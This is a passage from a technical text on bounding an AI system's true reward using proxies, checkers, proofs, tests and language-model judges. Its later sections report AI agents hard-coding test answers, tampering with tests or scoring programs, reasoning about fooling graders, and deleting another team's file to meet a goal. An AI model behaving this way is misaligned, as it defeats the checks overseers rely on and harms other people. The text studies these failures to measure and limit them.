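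Coarse ratings can be enough to determine a reply's average reward. Fang and colleagues ask only whether a reply exceeds each of two thresholds, and prove that if the noise is normally distributed, the answers determine the average reward and the amount of noise. For example, suppose 84% of raters put a reply above 0.4 and 50% put it above 0.7. Then the average reward is 0.7, and 0.4 is one standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation is 0.3. But in their experiments with real data, the labels came from other reward models and AI judges, and the thresholds were quantiles of those scores. Using quantiles makes the unit consistent but doesn't connect it to the true reward.

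Another anchor is a reply whose true reward is known. Suppose experts have established that a reference reply has a true reward of 0.9, and the reward model scores it 5 and a new reply 3. If each point of score corresponds to 0.1 of true reward, the new reply has a true reward of 0.7. If the developers don't know this conversion rate exactly, they should choose an excellent reply as the anchor and use a high estimate of the rate. At 0.2 per point, the new reply gets 0.5, which is below the true 0.7 but still a valid lower bound. For replies that score above the anchor, a high rate would overstate the gain, so the developers should give them 0.9. This assumes that differences in score are proportional to differences in true reward.

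Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, anchor the reward by letting raters reject every reply and assigning that option a reward of zero. A reply's reward is then the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses it over rejection, so a positive score means the reply is more likely than not to be acceptable. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable replies that ordinary best-of-N returned more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32, and refusing to answer when no candidate was acceptable cut these failures by 70%. But zero represents a different standard for each prompt. Rho and Lee expect raters to demand more of a factual answer than of a poem, so an average over prompts mixes several scales unless the developers know where each standard falls on a common scale.

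Developers can also avoid having to know where the reward's zero lies by bounding gains over a fixed reply to each prompt, y₀(x). The true gain is R(x, y) − R(x, y₀) and the proxy gain is r(x, y) − r(x, y₀), so the unknown c(x) cancels. If the proxy gain never exceeds the true gain, its average is a lower bound on the policy's improvement over always giving y₀. Both gains must still be in the same unit. *RRC* (2026) uses a rougher version that counts how many of several reference replies a new reply beats, so a reply that beats them all narrowly gets the same score as one that beats them all by a wide margin.

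Gains are the wrong quantity for choosing among replies to different prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of separately generated reference replies from each reply's score, the helpfulness of the selected replies fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six of their main reward models. The subtraction had removed information about which prompts had good replies.

### Subtracting a constant

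Once the scales match, subtracting a large enough constant turns any proxy with bounded error into a lower bound, as in Ishikawa and Tamano's method. If the proxy overstates the true reward by at most b, the lower bound is J(π, R̂) − b. But b has to cover the worst overstatement on any output, including outputs that nobody has seen. Suppose the clinic's reward model is usually within 0.05 of the truth but overrates one kind of fluent, invented answer by 0.9. An average score of 0.8 then gives a lower bound of −0.1, which is useless on a scale that starts at zero. The method subtracts 0.9 for every answer, even if almost all the policy's answers are fine.

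Subtraction works well when the error has a small, known limit, as with a timer that rounds to the nearest tenth of a second and so is never off by more than 0.05 seconds. Developers can also set a different allowance b(x) for each prompt and subtract only the average. If invented answers are possible on 10% of prompts, where the error can reach 0.9, and the error is at most 0.05 on the rest, the average allowance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, and the floor rises to 0.665. To raise the floor further, developers need to know something about how the true reward works.

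### Leaving out terms that are never negative

The cleaning robot's proxies were lower bounds because they left out only reward terms that are never negative. Leaving out only such terms gives a lower bound for any true reward that is a sum, because R − R̂ is then the sum of the omitted terms. For example, the clinic might award up to 0.5 for a correct dose, 0.3 for warning about drug interactions and 0.2 for a considerate tone. If a program can check the dose and the warning but not the tone, a reply that gets both right has a proxy score of 0.8 and a true reward between 0.8 and 1.

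The bound fails if the omitted part includes a penalty. A reply that also tells the patient to stop taking another medicine might deserve a deduction of 0.4, leaving it worth at most 0.6. The bound can also fail when the parts multiply rather than add. If quality is correctness times clarity, a clear reply (0.9) that is mostly wrong (0.2) is worth 0.18, but a proxy that leaves out correctness gives it 0.9. It is generally safe to set the missing quantity to its minimum, which here means setting correctness to zero and getting a lower bound of zero.

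*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world whose state has several attributes, each with a minimum. True utility rises with every attribute, but the agent's proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. The paper proves that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

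Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each attribute has a minimum of zero and starts at 5. True utility is then 20, the highest possible. Maximising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.07 and lowers diversity and well-being to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, and true utility falls from 20 to the same value.

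The proxy was a valid lower bound throughout. At the start it understated the true utility by 10, but optimisation removed the difference by using up the attributes the proxy omitted. A developer who sees a lower bound of 14.1 shouldn't expect those attributes to add much to it.

If the attributes a proxy omits can be negative, the lower bound has to include their minimum. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. If both features have a minimum of zero, maximising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the minimum of y is −10 instead, x rises to 4.32, but y falls to −10 and true utility to −5.68. The correct lower bound is the proxy plus the minimum of y, which equals the true utility in both cases. If y has no known minimum, the proxy gives no lower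 bound on true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least a given utility, ignoring the attributes' minimums. If this set is *compact* (it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction) for every level of utility, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

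Neth argues that the condition is too weak to explain why proxies fail, because it doesn't establish whether the minimums are low enough. In the example with minimums of zero, an agent that starts with 2 of each feature has a utility of 4, and maximising the proxy raises it to 4.25, which Neth credits to the lower bound. If the agent starts with 3 of each, the same optimisation lowers utility from 6 to 4.25. Neth also finds the condition too strong, since it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. Such a function is above some level everywhere, so the set for that level contains every state that satisfies the constraint, and this set is unbounded. Yet proxies fail for such functions too.

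Both criticisms are right, and the second matters for reward models. The clinic's 0-to-1 scale has a lowest value, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about unlimited losses doesn't apply to it, but a loss could still be as large as 1, the full width of the scale.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* requires that every best state leaves some omitted feature above its minimum. The state that maximises the proxy then can't be a best state, so regret is positive. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that any feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are today. We don't need either condition to lower-bound the true reward, but we do need a known minimum for whatever the proxy leaves out.

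Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that can't change the attributes omitted from the proxy. A proxy that uses those attributes' starting values is then exactly right. They doubt that anyone can keep a large and partly unknown set of attributes fixed. A weaker guarantee, that no omitted attribute falls below its starting value, would still be enough for a lower bound.

### Filling gaps with the worst value

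Sometimes developers can observe the true reward, but only for some outputs. They can keep the observed rewards and give every other output the lowest value the scale allows, m. The result is a pointwise lower bound, because it equals R where R is known and can't exceed R elsewhere. If a share p of the policy's outputs is unrated and the others average r̄, then

J(π, R) ≥ (1 − p) · r̄ + p · m

For example, suppose experts have rated 90% of the clinic's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.85. The true average is at least 0.765, the value if every unrated answer scored 0, and at most 0.865, the value if every unrated answer scored 1.

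These limits are named after the economist Charles Manski, who developed them for missing data in the social sciences. They require no assumption about why a rating is missing, so they remain valid even if the experts skipped the worst answers. The usual alternative is to assume that the missing answers resemble the rated ones, which would give exactly 0.85. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that such an assumption may greatly reduce credibility.

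The range between the limits is p times the width of the scale. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that more data of the same kind can't narrow it. If one answer in ten goes unrated, the range is a tenth of the scale whether there are a thousand answers or a million. Narrowing it requires rating a larger share of the answers or making further assumptions. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves that the limits on an average rating are the tightest possible without either, and notes that they cover the whole scale if every rating is missing. The method has often disappointed people in practice. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried it on surveys in 1953 and gave it up because the results were so conservative.

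Worst-case values are more useful when the search also uses them to rank replies. In the earlier example with two common replies and a rare, worse one, the flawed proxy ranked the rare reply first. Suppose raters have scored the two common replies correctly and have never seen the rare one. Assigning the rare reply a value of zero ranks it last. Best-of-100 then returns the best reply almost every time, and the lower bound and true value are both 0.9, compared with a true value of 0.466 under the flawed proxy.

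It helped that the best reply was among the rated ones. For open-ended text, almost every output is new, so p is close to 1 and the floor is close to m. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) deals with a milder form of this problem. It estimates how well a new policy for assigning reviewers to papers would work, using the expertise that reviewers reported under the old policy. The new policy may create pairings that the old one never would, so the study gives those pairings the lowest score on the questionnaire. The more the two policies differ, the more scores the study has to fill in this way.

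The construction also gives no bound unless the true reward has a minimum. The lowest mark on a rating form may not be that minimum. If raters give 0 both to a useless answer and to one that could kill a patient, the scale doesn't limit how bad an unseen answer may be.

### Taking the minimum over candidate rewards

Designers may not know the true reward but be able to list the possibilities. If the true reward is in a set of candidates, the lowest value that any candidate gives an output is a lower bound on its true value:

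R̂(x, y) = min over all candidates r of r(x, y) ≤ R(x, y)

The minimum can't be higher than R, because R is one of the candidates. One can also compute each candidate's expected value for the whole policy and take the lowest. This bound is at least as high, because the same candidate must then be used for every output. Suppose a robot's route crosses one cell of mud and one of gravel. One candidate assigns 1 to mud and 0 to gravel, and the other does the reverse. The whole route totals 1 under either candidate, so the bound is 1. Taking the minimum cell by cell gives 0, because it uses a different candidate for each cell.

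*Inverse reward design* is a way of finding the candidates. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in light of the environments the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the reward says nothing sensible about lava, and the robot later meets some. Their model makes a written reward more probable the better its consequences in the training environment:

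P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The parameter β expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Since lava never appeared in training, a reward that penalises it heavily would have produced the same training behaviour as one that ignores it, so the data can't distinguish between them. The robot samples possible rewards from this distribution and chooses the route with the highest worst-case value across the sample. If the short route through lava is worth 0.9 under one sampled reward and 0.1 under another, while the long route is worth 0.7 under both, the robot takes the long route.

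In simulation, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no sensor reading that identified lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared taking the minimum at each step with taking it over the whole route. The stepwise version is more cautious in theory, and it was much more reliable in their tests. They suggest that this is because they sampled only a limited number of rewards. The stepwise minimum works if at least one sampled reward penalises each danger, while the whole-route minimum requires a single sampled reward that penalises them all.

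The arbitrary zero of each candidate reward can also change which action a cautious robot chooses. Suppose actions A and B are worth 0.9 and 0.5 under one candidate, and 0.4 and 0.5 under another. Their minimums are 0.4 and 0.5, so the robot picks B. Adding 1 to both values under the second candidate doesn't change which action is better under it, but the minimums become 0.9 and 0.5, and the robot picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that "rewards need a reference point". They tried giving the starting state the same value under every candidate, and also tried this with the average behaviour from training. The second method worked best in their tests. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, lists a similar comparison with a baseline among its options. With a shared reference point, the worst case is a lower bound on the gain over that point. It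 is a lower bound on total value only if we know the reference point's value.

The guarantee disappears if the true reward isn't among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they warn that if the features were the colour values of the terrain, probably no weighted sum would represent the designer's aims well. Sampling adds another gap, since the true reward could be in the full set but not in the sample. Enlarging the set makes it more likely to contain the truth but can only lower the minimum. In the limit, a set that contains every function from outputs to scores between 0 and 1 gives a floor of zero. The authors also point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. (Candidate sets estimated from data, including ensembles of reward models, hold the truth at best with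 some probability, and a later section takes them up.)

### Limiting how fast the reward can change

The last construction extends known rewards to nearby outputs. Suppose that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance d. It is then *Lipschitz* with constant L. If xᵢ is an output with a known reward, another output x can be worse by at most L · d(x, xᵢ). Every labelled output gives such a bound, and the highest is still valid because none of them exceeds R(x):

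R̂(x) = maxᵢ [R(xᵢ) − L · d(x, xᵢ)] ≤ R(x)

Suppose outputs lie on a line, L = 2, and the labels are 0.5 at position 0 and 0.9 at position 1. At position 0.7, the first label guarantees a reward of only 0.5 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.9, but the second guarantees 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the bound is 0.3. No higher bound is possible without further assumptions, because R̂ itself matches both labels and never changes faster than L, so it could be the true reward.

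The bound falls quickly with distance from the labels. In this example it is negative between 0.25 and 0.55, so on a scale that starts at zero it adds nothing there. The bound and the true reward can differ by up to 2L times the distance to the nearest label, so keeping them within 0.1 of each other requires every output to lie within 0.025 of a label. That takes 20 labels on a line of length 1. With ten features, each running from 0 to 1, and distance defined as the largest difference in any feature, it takes 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. Language models represent text with far more features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model.

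A suitable distance is also hard to find for text. Counting changed characters doesn't work, because "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character and may have true rewards of 1 and 0. L would then have to be at least 1 per character, so the lower bound for a reply one character away from a perfect one would already be zero. Distances between a language model's internal representations track meaning better, but nobody has proved that replies with similar representations must have similar true rewards, and an optimiser that searches for high scores is likely to find exceptions.

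Labelled examples can't establish L either. The steepest change among them gives only a lower limit on L, and the construction needs an upper limit. In the example on the line, the two labels differ by 0.4 over a distance of 1. Someone who concluded that L was 0.4 would get a bound of 0.7 at the point 0.78, instead of 0.3. Designing the reward model so that its scores change slowly doesn't help, because the true reward may still change fast.

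The construction is more promising when the output is a physical quantity. If a system chooses an insulin dose, clinicians may be able to say how much harm an extra unit could do to a given patient, and the distance between two outputs is the difference in dose. For free text, the construction is easiest to defend for replies that experts know to be equivalent, such as approved wordings of the same instruction with the same dose. The distance between these replies is zero by definition, so a label for one applies to all, and L does not need to be estimated.

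## Automatic checkers and their false acceptances

A proof is either valid or invalid, and developers often grade programs as either correct or incorrect. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and the proxy is an automatic checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The expected true reward is then the share of outputs that are good, and the expected proxy reward is the share that pass.

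A *false acceptance* is a bad output that passes, and a *false rejection* is a good output that fails. Together they account for the whole difference between the two averages:

J(π, R) = Pr(pass) − Pr(pass and bad) + Pr(fail and good)

The proxy R̂ exceeds the true reward R only when the checker accepts a bad output, so R̂ ≤ R everywhere exactly when there are no such false acceptances. Such a checker is *sound*. Its pass rate is a lower bound on the share of good outputs even if it rejects most of them, because false rejections only lower the pass rate.

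### Sufficient and necessary checks

If a check tests for a *sufficient* condition, every output that passes is good, so the pass rate is a lower bound on the true reward, which here is the share of good outputs. The pass rate is an upper bound if the condition is *necessary*, because then every good output passes.

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers. One necessary check is that the answer is in ascending order, but an empty list passes it. Another is that the answer contains exactly the numbers in the original list, but the unsorted list passes that. An answer that passes both checks must be the sorted list, so the two are together sufficient.

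Most tasks have no such short and complete list of conditions. Suppose 55% of the clinic's answers match, word for word, an answer that its doctors have approved for that question, which is a sufficient check. Suppose also that 90% of the answers name the right drug, give a dose in the licensed range and mention known interactions, which are all necessary. The share of good answers is then between 55% and 90%. If the clinic adds another necessary check, the upper limit may drop to 82%, but the lower limit stays at 55%. To use 82% as the lower limit, the clinic would need a reason to believe that an answer that passes all the necessary checks can't be bad in some other way, and even twenty checks don't provide that reason if they all overlook the same mistake.

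An unsound checker can still give a floor if the developers know how often it passes bad outputs. Let p be the pass rate and α the share of bad outputs that pass. If a share q of the outputs is good, the pass rate is at most q + α(1 − q), and therefore

q ≥ (p − α) / (1 − α)

If a checker passes 80% of outputs and α, the share of bad outputs it passes, is 5%, then at least 78.9% of the outputs are good. The share of passing outputs that are bad also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a checker passes every good output and 5% of the bad ones. About 1% of the passing outputs are bad if 80% of all outputs are good, but 71% are bad if the task is so hard that only 2% of all outputs are good.

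The value of α also changes with the policy. Most automatic checkers give the same output the same verdict every time, so if an optimiser finds one bad output that passes, it can produce that output on every attempt, which raises α to 1. α has to be zero for the lower bound to hold however hard developers optimise.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

In practice, the closest thing to a sound checker is a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Lean turns each proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. If an AI system generates a million candidate proofs, the kernel rejects the invalid ones, so the system gets no credit for them.

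Lean's kernel could still contain a bug, although its small size makes bugs easier to find. Lean also lets users add their own axioms and mark gaps in a proof with "sorry", which produces only a warning. A reward program that tested only whether the file compiled would pass an unfinished proof, so it also has to check which axioms the theorem depends on. False rejections are more common than false acceptances, since a valid proof fails if nobody has written it in Lean or if checking it takes too long.

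A checked proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. In ordinary arithmetic, only 5 satisfies x − 5 = 0, but if a translator declares x to be a natural number, Lean will accept a proof that 3 is also a solution. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them.

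Some translation errors are harmless, because proving the formal statement is sufficient if it implies the intended one, even if it is stronger than necessary. But if the translator weakened the theorem, for instance by adding an assumption, the proof may not establish the intended theorem.

Weak translations are especially dangerous when the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof. Suppose 5% of its translations are wrong in a way that makes them easy to prove, and it can prove all of these but only 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 translations, it will prove 50 wrong statements and 95 correct ones, so about a third of its checked proofs will be of wrong statements, even if the kernel checks every proof correctly.

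People can reduce this risk by fixing the statement before the search for a proof begins. Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, but they also have to read the definitions it uses, since an error in a definition changes what the theorem means. They can test a definition by proving simple facts that ought to follow from it, though a wrong definition may pass all these tests. Proofs about software have the same weakness. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it.

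### Unit tests and what maintainers accept

A *unit test* runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the expected result is right, a correct program must pass. But passing rarely guarantees that a program is correct, because a limited set of tests can't cover every input, and a program can pass by storing the answers to the tested ones. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes AI agents that often do this, or that tamper with the tests, and that reason explicitly about fooling the grader.

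The best-known measurements concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The AI system gets a problem report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change solves the problem and leaves other functions working.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. METR took this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divided the AI models' approval rates by it. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were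 on average 24 percentage points higher than their approval rates. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, so this gap is the share of all changes that passed the tests but that maintainers would reject. If the true reward is a maintainer's approval, the test score exceeds it by this amount on average, and a lower bound should subtract it. The adjusted gap is less suitable for a lower bound because the adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones.

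If the true reward is only that the code works, not all of these rejections are false acceptances by the tests. The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. METR also points out that the AI models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 35 points may not hold for current models. METR checked for false rejections by having the maintainers review changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem.

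OpenAI found many more false rejections because it audited problems that were likely to have them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

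These flaws make test scores too low, so the scores are still valid lower bounds, but looser ones. The audit can't establish that false acceptances are rare, because it excluded the problems that o3 always passed, where tests that accept too much would be easiest to miss.

OpenAI also found that several leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. A remembered fix may be correct, in which case accepting it isn't a false acceptance. But the resulting pass rate is an average over problems the model has already seen, so it doesn't give a lower bound on the pass rate for new ones.

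A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, did find tests that were too lenient. It covered SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The leading models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. Human engineers judged that in 9.4% of all tasks, the main flaw was tests that could pass an incomplete solution. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 4.1%.

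The higher figure, 9.4%, may miss some tasks with weak tests, because the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks and the figure counts only those where weak tests were the main problem. If it covered every task with weak tests, a model with a pass rate of 80.3% would have truly solved at least 70.9% of the tasks, but the audit doesn't support that bound. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, mostly by flaws that produce false rejections, and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

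Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to come closer to a sufficient set of checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 projects wrote the grading criteria. A change must meet every *blocker*, a requirement that a maintainer would reject the change for failing, so each blocker is a necessary check. Cognition says that maintainers would approve any change that meets all the criteria, which would make the criteria jointly sufficient.

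Each task's author looks for false acceptances by acting as a lazy or adversarial programmer and trying to pass with a bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the official one, to check for false rejections. Some tasks use a language model to adapt the tests to the names a solution chooses, which would have avoided the problem with "get_annotation". This reduces false rejections, but a careless adaptation could remove the test that a bad solution would have failed.

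Lu and colleagues report in one place a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another 81% fewer misclassifications, which would include false rejections. Only the false-positive rate affects whether the lower bound is valid, and a developer needs to know its absolute size. An 81% reduction leaves a rate of 1.9% if the original was 10%, and 9.5% if it was 50%.

Whether a rejection counts as an error can depend on the choice of true reward. In one of their examples, the task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. The program behaved correctly, but the change failed a blocker because a later edit to the function could separate the lines. The rejection is false if the true reward is correct behaviour today, but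 correct if the true reward includes ease of maintenance.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blockers than the previous version. Some criteria fail a change that fixes a bug in one place but leaves the same bug in another. Claude Opus 5.5, the highest scorer at launch, got 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. The tasks are also larger, so stricter grading may explain only part of the drop. While preparing the benchmark, Cognition found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted, so maintainers' approval is also a proxy with false acceptances.

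### Agents that cheat when they can

Coding benchmarks mostly measure honest failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its metric is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% of runs.

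Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, which directly produces a false acceptance, and reaching a goal in a harmful way. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. A checker that measured only free space would accept this, because it omits a penalty for the harm that belongs in the true reward.

Even the lowest rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, matters if opportunities to cheat are frequent. At that rate, an agent with 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan as saying that the rate should be "very close to 0%" for this reason.

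A developer can't simply subtract one of these cheating rates from an agent's score on other work, because the rates depend on the instructions and on what opportunities to cheat the scenarios offer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for the same model on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, where Grok reached 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control.

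### Language models as judges

Developers ask language models to judge the many requirements that nobody can write a test for. These judges can also catch false acceptances that tests miss. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily store the answers or edit the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and adding tests that the agents hadn't seen improved detection very little.

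Judges aren't sound, however. In Wahi's study, using the judge's preferred vocabulary was enough to raise its approval rate.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) measured how often a safety judge accepts unsafe replies. They drew 256 replies from a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to each of 714 prompts designed to test whether a model will produce harmful content. They filtered the replies with Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, and treated the ratings of a separate classifier from the HarmBench project as correct. When they drew a single reply and it passed the filter, the HarmBench classifier rated it unsafe 9.1% of the time. The rate would probably be lower for everyday prompts, which rarely invite harmful replies, and the HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes.

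### How selection multiplies rare false acceptances

Developers often combine a filter with a reward model. In *constrained best-of-N*, the system draws N replies, discards those that fail the filter, and returns the remaining reply that the reward model scores highest. If none passes, it gives no answer. Wachi and colleagues study how often the returned reply is unsafe. Their toy problem has three types of reply:

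| Type of reply | Share of draws | True reward | Standard deviation of the reward model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes the filter | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, passes the filter | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe, fails the filter | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The reward model's errors average zero for every type of reply, but they vary much more for the unsafe replies that pass. With one draw, 2.3% of the returned replies are unsafe and the mean true reward is about 0.786. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% are unsafe and the mean true reward is 0.200.

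This happens because only the highest scores matter when N is large. To score above 1.6, a safe reply needs an error of four standard deviations, while an unsafe reply needs only 1.4 standard deviations. Among 8,192 draws, an average of 0.1 safe replies score above 1.6, compared with 6.6 unsafe replies that passed the filter. The highest-scoring reply is therefore almost always unsafe.

Wachi and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Suppose a score threshold can be raised as N grows so that the expected number of safe, accepted replies above it falls to zero while the expected number of unsafe, accepted ones grows without limit. The chance of returning an unsafe reply then approaches 100%. This happens only if both the filter and the reward model fail. When they chose at random among the accepted replies instead of using the reward model, the unsafe share stayed near its starting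 level however large N was. A sound filter would accept no unsafe replies, so the reward model would have none to favour.

Small average errors don't prevent the problem. Wachi and colleagues prove this with a case like the earlier one of the rare, worst reply, which best-of-N returned whenever it was drawn. If the rare reply is unsafe but passes the filter, the average errors of both the filter and the reward model can be as small as one likes, and a large enough N will still return it almost every time. (Best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most N, but this limit is no help once N is that large.)

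In the toy problem, a developer who subtracted the single-draw rate of 2.3% would certify that 97.7% of the answers returned by best-of-8,192 are safe, when the true share is 0.04%.

The effect was much smaller with real language models, and its direction depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues ranked the same filtered replies with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork:

| Returned replies that were unsafe | Beaver | Skywork |
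|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| At N = 256, because no safe reply was available | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| At N = 256, because an unsafe reply outscored every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

A larger N makes it more likely that at least one reply is safe, which helps under either reward model. With Beaver, unsafe replies outscored the safe ones often enough to outweigh this benefit. With Skywork they didn't, but the result covers N only up to 256.

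The proposed remedy, *constrained pessimistic sampling*, limits the reward model's scores to a fixed range and then draws at random from the accepted replies, with higher probabilities for higher scores, instead of always returning the top scorer. A penalty with strength β reduces how much the probability concentrates on a few replies. The formula for these probabilities implies that the method never multiplies an accepted reply's probability by more than 1 + (range of scores)/β. With scores limited to between 0 and 4, as in the toy problem, and β = 1, the factor is at most 5. Unsafe replies make up 2.5% of the accepted ones there, so the method would return them at most 12.5% of the time for any N.

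That limit depends on how many unsafe replies the filter accepts to begin with, and the method can't identify them. It can also do worse than ordinary selection when the reward model ranks safe replies well. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-N. Wachi and colleagues' proofs also cover only independently drawn replies. An agent that revises its output after each verdict could find false acceptances faster.

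## Subtracting uncertainty from a learned reward

Where no program can check an output, developers can try to turn a reward model's score r into a lower bound by subtracting an allowance for overstatement:

R̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − U(x, y)

Subtracting an allowance U, or *width*, from the learned reward r gives r − U, where U is never negative. This is a pointwise lower bound exactly when the true reward R is at least r − U for every output.

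Subtracting a constant, or a fixed allowance for each prompt, is a special case of subtracting an uncertainty width U. If U varies between replies to the same prompt, subtracting it can change which reply ranks first. A familiar reply that scores 0.8 with a width of 0.1 ends up at 0.7, above a strange one that scores 0.95 with a width of 0.5 and ends up at 0.45. Researchers call this approach *pessimism*. It is hard to know whether U is large enough for the result to be a lower bound on the true reward.

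### Why a separate bound for each candidate fails

Suppose the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a known standard deviation, the *standard error*, of 0.1. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors from a reply's score gives a 95% lower bound on its true reward. If someone picked the reply before seeing any scores, this bound exceeds the true reward 5% of the time.

Best-of-1,000 picks the reply with the highest score. About 50 of the 1,000 candidates will have bounds that exceed their true rewards. These candidates have the largest upward errors, so they tend to score highest and be selected. If every candidate has a true reward of 0.5, the highest score averages 0.82. Subtracting 0.16 gives a supposed lower bound of 0.66, and the selected reply's bound will almost certainly exceed its true reward. The problem is milder when the candidates differ in quality, because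 part of the winner's lead is then real. This selection effect is the *optimiser's curse* that Smith and Winkler described, and subtracting an ordinary confidence margin doesn't remove it.

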